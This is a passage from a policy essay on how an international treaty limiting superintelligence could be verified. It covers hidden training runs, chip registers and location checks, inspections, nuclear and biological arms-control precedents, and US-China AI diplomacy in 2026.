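| 100 days at one site, after three years of better algorithms | 5,400 | 7.5 megawatts |
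| 300 days, ten sites and better algorithms | 180 | 0.25 megawatts |

The last version would fit into ten ordinary office buildings. Each building would still hold eleven times as many chips as the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, which explains why the draft's limit is so low.

Slowing down a secret training run or splitting it across sites has drawbacks for a state that is cheating. A run that lasts 300 days gives informers three times as long to talk as a 100-day run. Chips at different sites have to exchange data over slower connections, so they spend some of their time waiting, and inspectors could find any of the extra sites. If a single large site has a 60% chance of discovery and each of ten small ones has a 10% chance, the chance that inspectors find at least one of the ten is about 65%. Splitting the run this way makes it harder to detect only if each small site's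 chance of discovery is below about 9%.

Better algorithms make the whole project smaller without that drawback, and the table's figures depend only on the recent trend continuing for three years. A ban on research would slow the trend if scientists obeyed it, but a secret laboratory would be working on better algorithms itself.

### Methods of checking

Inspectors can find hidden sites more easily if they know where most of the world's chips are. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways for states to check one another, using features built into chips, separate devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers. They think these methods could eventually work, but say that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the devices.

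| Method | What it could show | Readiness | How a state might get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is | Governments could start with sales records | Smuggled, older or secretly made chips |
| Inspections | How many chips a site has and what they are doing | Possible now if the host agrees | Undeclared sites |
| Devices on chips | Location, and later a record of the work | Location software exists, but secure records need more work | Tampering, or chips without the device |
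| Devices on networks | Whether many chips are training one model | Needs development and testing | Training methods that need little communication |
| Interviews | Banned research and hidden sites | Possible now | Coaching or threatening staff |

A register of chips makes spot checks effective. If 1% of registered chips were doing illegal training, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But these checks would miss any chips that weren't registered. Scher and colleagues therefore want states to track down existing chips as well as new ones, using sales records, electricity use and surprise inspections.

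Nvidia chips pass through a few known suppliers, but chips from a Chinese factory may go straight to a Chinese data centre. American export controls have encouraged China to build those factories, so in ten years inspectors may have a second supply chain to monitor, one that is much harder to track.

A chip can help prove where it is by answering coded messages from a server at a known place. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the answer comes back within five thousandths, the chip is probably no more than 500 kilometres away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. This would help an honest owner find stolen chips, but a government planning to cheat would not install it, so a treaty would need a version that owners could not remove or fool.

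A network device that limited traffic between groups of chips would let a company serve its customers but make a large training run very slow. During training, huge numbers of chips keep exchanging updates to the same model, whereas small groups of chips can work separately when a finished model answers questions.

Training a model has become harder to distinguish from using one, because developers now do some training by having a model produce millions of answers and rewarding the good ones. Much of that work looks like ordinary use. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that telling harmless AI work from dangerous work is one of the hard parts of verification.

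Interviews need no new technology. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the banned research, so inspectors could talk to a good share of them. But an engineer whose family lives under a cheating government has strong reasons to lie. Private interviews, and asylum for people who report violations, would make interviews more useful, but governments have rarely agreed readily to either.

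### What inspectors would have to see

To confirm that a training run is legal, an inspector may need to know its size, its methods and something about the finished model. A Chinese inspector could use that knowledge to help Chinese developers, and an American inspector could likewise help American ones. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2009), more intrusive arms control monitoring is generally harder to negotiate and costs more to run.

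One way to reduce the conflict is to let a machine do the looking:

1. During training, the chips regularly record a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights and send it to the inspectors. The fingerprint does not reveal the weights.
2. The developer keeps a full record of the training in its own building.
3. Inspectors later pick a few short stretches at random.
4. A computer that both sides have checked repeats those stretches in a sealed room.
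5. It reports only whether the results match the fingerprints and whether the work was within the rules.

The inspectors never see the weights or the code. But both sides have to trust the computer, and intelligence agencies are very good at hiding things in equipment. The method also covers only chips that record fingerprints.

Tip-offs create a similar problem. If the NSA learned of a hidden Chinese data centre by hacking an official's phone, it could lose that source by telling the inspectors. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, warns that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the agencies and the international inspectors. Iraq is an example of the risk to inspectors. In 1999 it emerged that American intelligence had used United Nations inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Iraq had for years accused the inspectors of spying, and the news gave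 other governments a reason to refuse inspections.

A state project would worsen the conflict between inspection and secrecy. A company can show foreign inspectors around a commercial data centre without revealing military secrets. If the government moved the same chips to an NSA site, the agency would almost certainly refuse to let inspectors in, because the building would also handle intercepted messages. A government that might want an agreement later therefore has a reason to keep frontier training out of its secret agencies now.

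### Nuclear weapons and germ weapons

Supporters of a treaty usually look to nuclear arms control. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check these declarations and install seals and cameras.

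Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it belonged to the treaty and inspectors regularly visited its declared material. They discovered how large the programme was only after the Gulf War of 1991. A stronger agreement from 1997 lets inspectors visit undeclared places and take samples. Enriching uranium leaves tiny particles that inspectors can pick up with a cloth years later. Training an AI model leaves no comparable trace, and it produces a file that someone can copy and carry away.

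The United States and the Soviet Union also inspected each other. The START treaty of 1991 limited long-range missiles and bombers, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Since the Cold War* (2009) judges that its very elaborate verification scheme worked. Under an earlier missile treaty, American inspectors lived outside the gates of a Soviet factory at Votkinsk and checked what came out. Inspectors could do something similar at chip factories, which is perhaps the most useful idea for AI negotiators to borrow. Such arrangements last only while both governments want them. The last treaty in the START series expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation.

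The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a state can hide the scale of its cheating when a treaty provides no inspections. The convention banned germ weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its secret programme. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American officials were suspicious but could not prove what had happened. They learned how big the programme was after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

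Despite its size, Biopreparat stayed hidden for about fifteen years because its buildings had a believable civilian purpose, and AI data centres have an even more believable one. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, later said he had believed the Americans were secretly cheating too. The United States had ended its programme in 1969, but without inspections the Soviet Union had no good way to confirm this.

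Countries spent years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft agreement, partly because it thought inspectors would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats. American AI companies and the NSA would make the same complaint about inspections under an AI treaty.

Frontier training in 2026 is closer to the nuclear case because it depends on scarce equipment from a few factories. AI research is more like biology, where small teams use ordinary tools and the same experiment can serve good or bad purposes. As better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs, training will become more like biology too. A treaty based on counting chips would therefore work best if states signed it soon.

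### The calls to slow down

Some of the people who build frontier AI asked for a slower pace in 2026. Staff at AI companies did so in a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its competitors did. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

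Those promises cover who may watch the work but don't limit its speed. They could still be useful practice for a treaty, because companies would learn how to let outsiders in without losing their secrets.

Trump took the opposite view, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. Yet his government was already talking to China. Chinese officials had confirmed in May that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue on AI, The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance* reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that a main aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", which both governments can support without giving up anything themselves.

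At their Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese leaders agreed to hold another exchange by November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Beijing's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* A treaty would require the two sides to agree on much harder definitions than this.

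Bessent set out modest goals on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later.

Bessent announced afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action. He said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account was vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a report from the state news agency Xinhua that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI "under human control". The promise builds on one from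 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise would be very hard to verify, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation or simply approved it. It also would not stop either country from building superintelligence.

On 20 November Trump went further, saying that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". This was a change from his position in September, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. None of the results announced after Shenzhen limits training or lets either country inspect the other's data centres. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions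 on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, thought even the limited results of September might be close to the most the United States and China could achieve. China is close enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits. He still saw value in talks because they could help both governments understand the risks.

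The incident channel may be the most practical result. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, who expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. They would probably also need technical staff who could judge the reports. A treaty on superintelligence would require all of this, plus far more access to each other's data centres.
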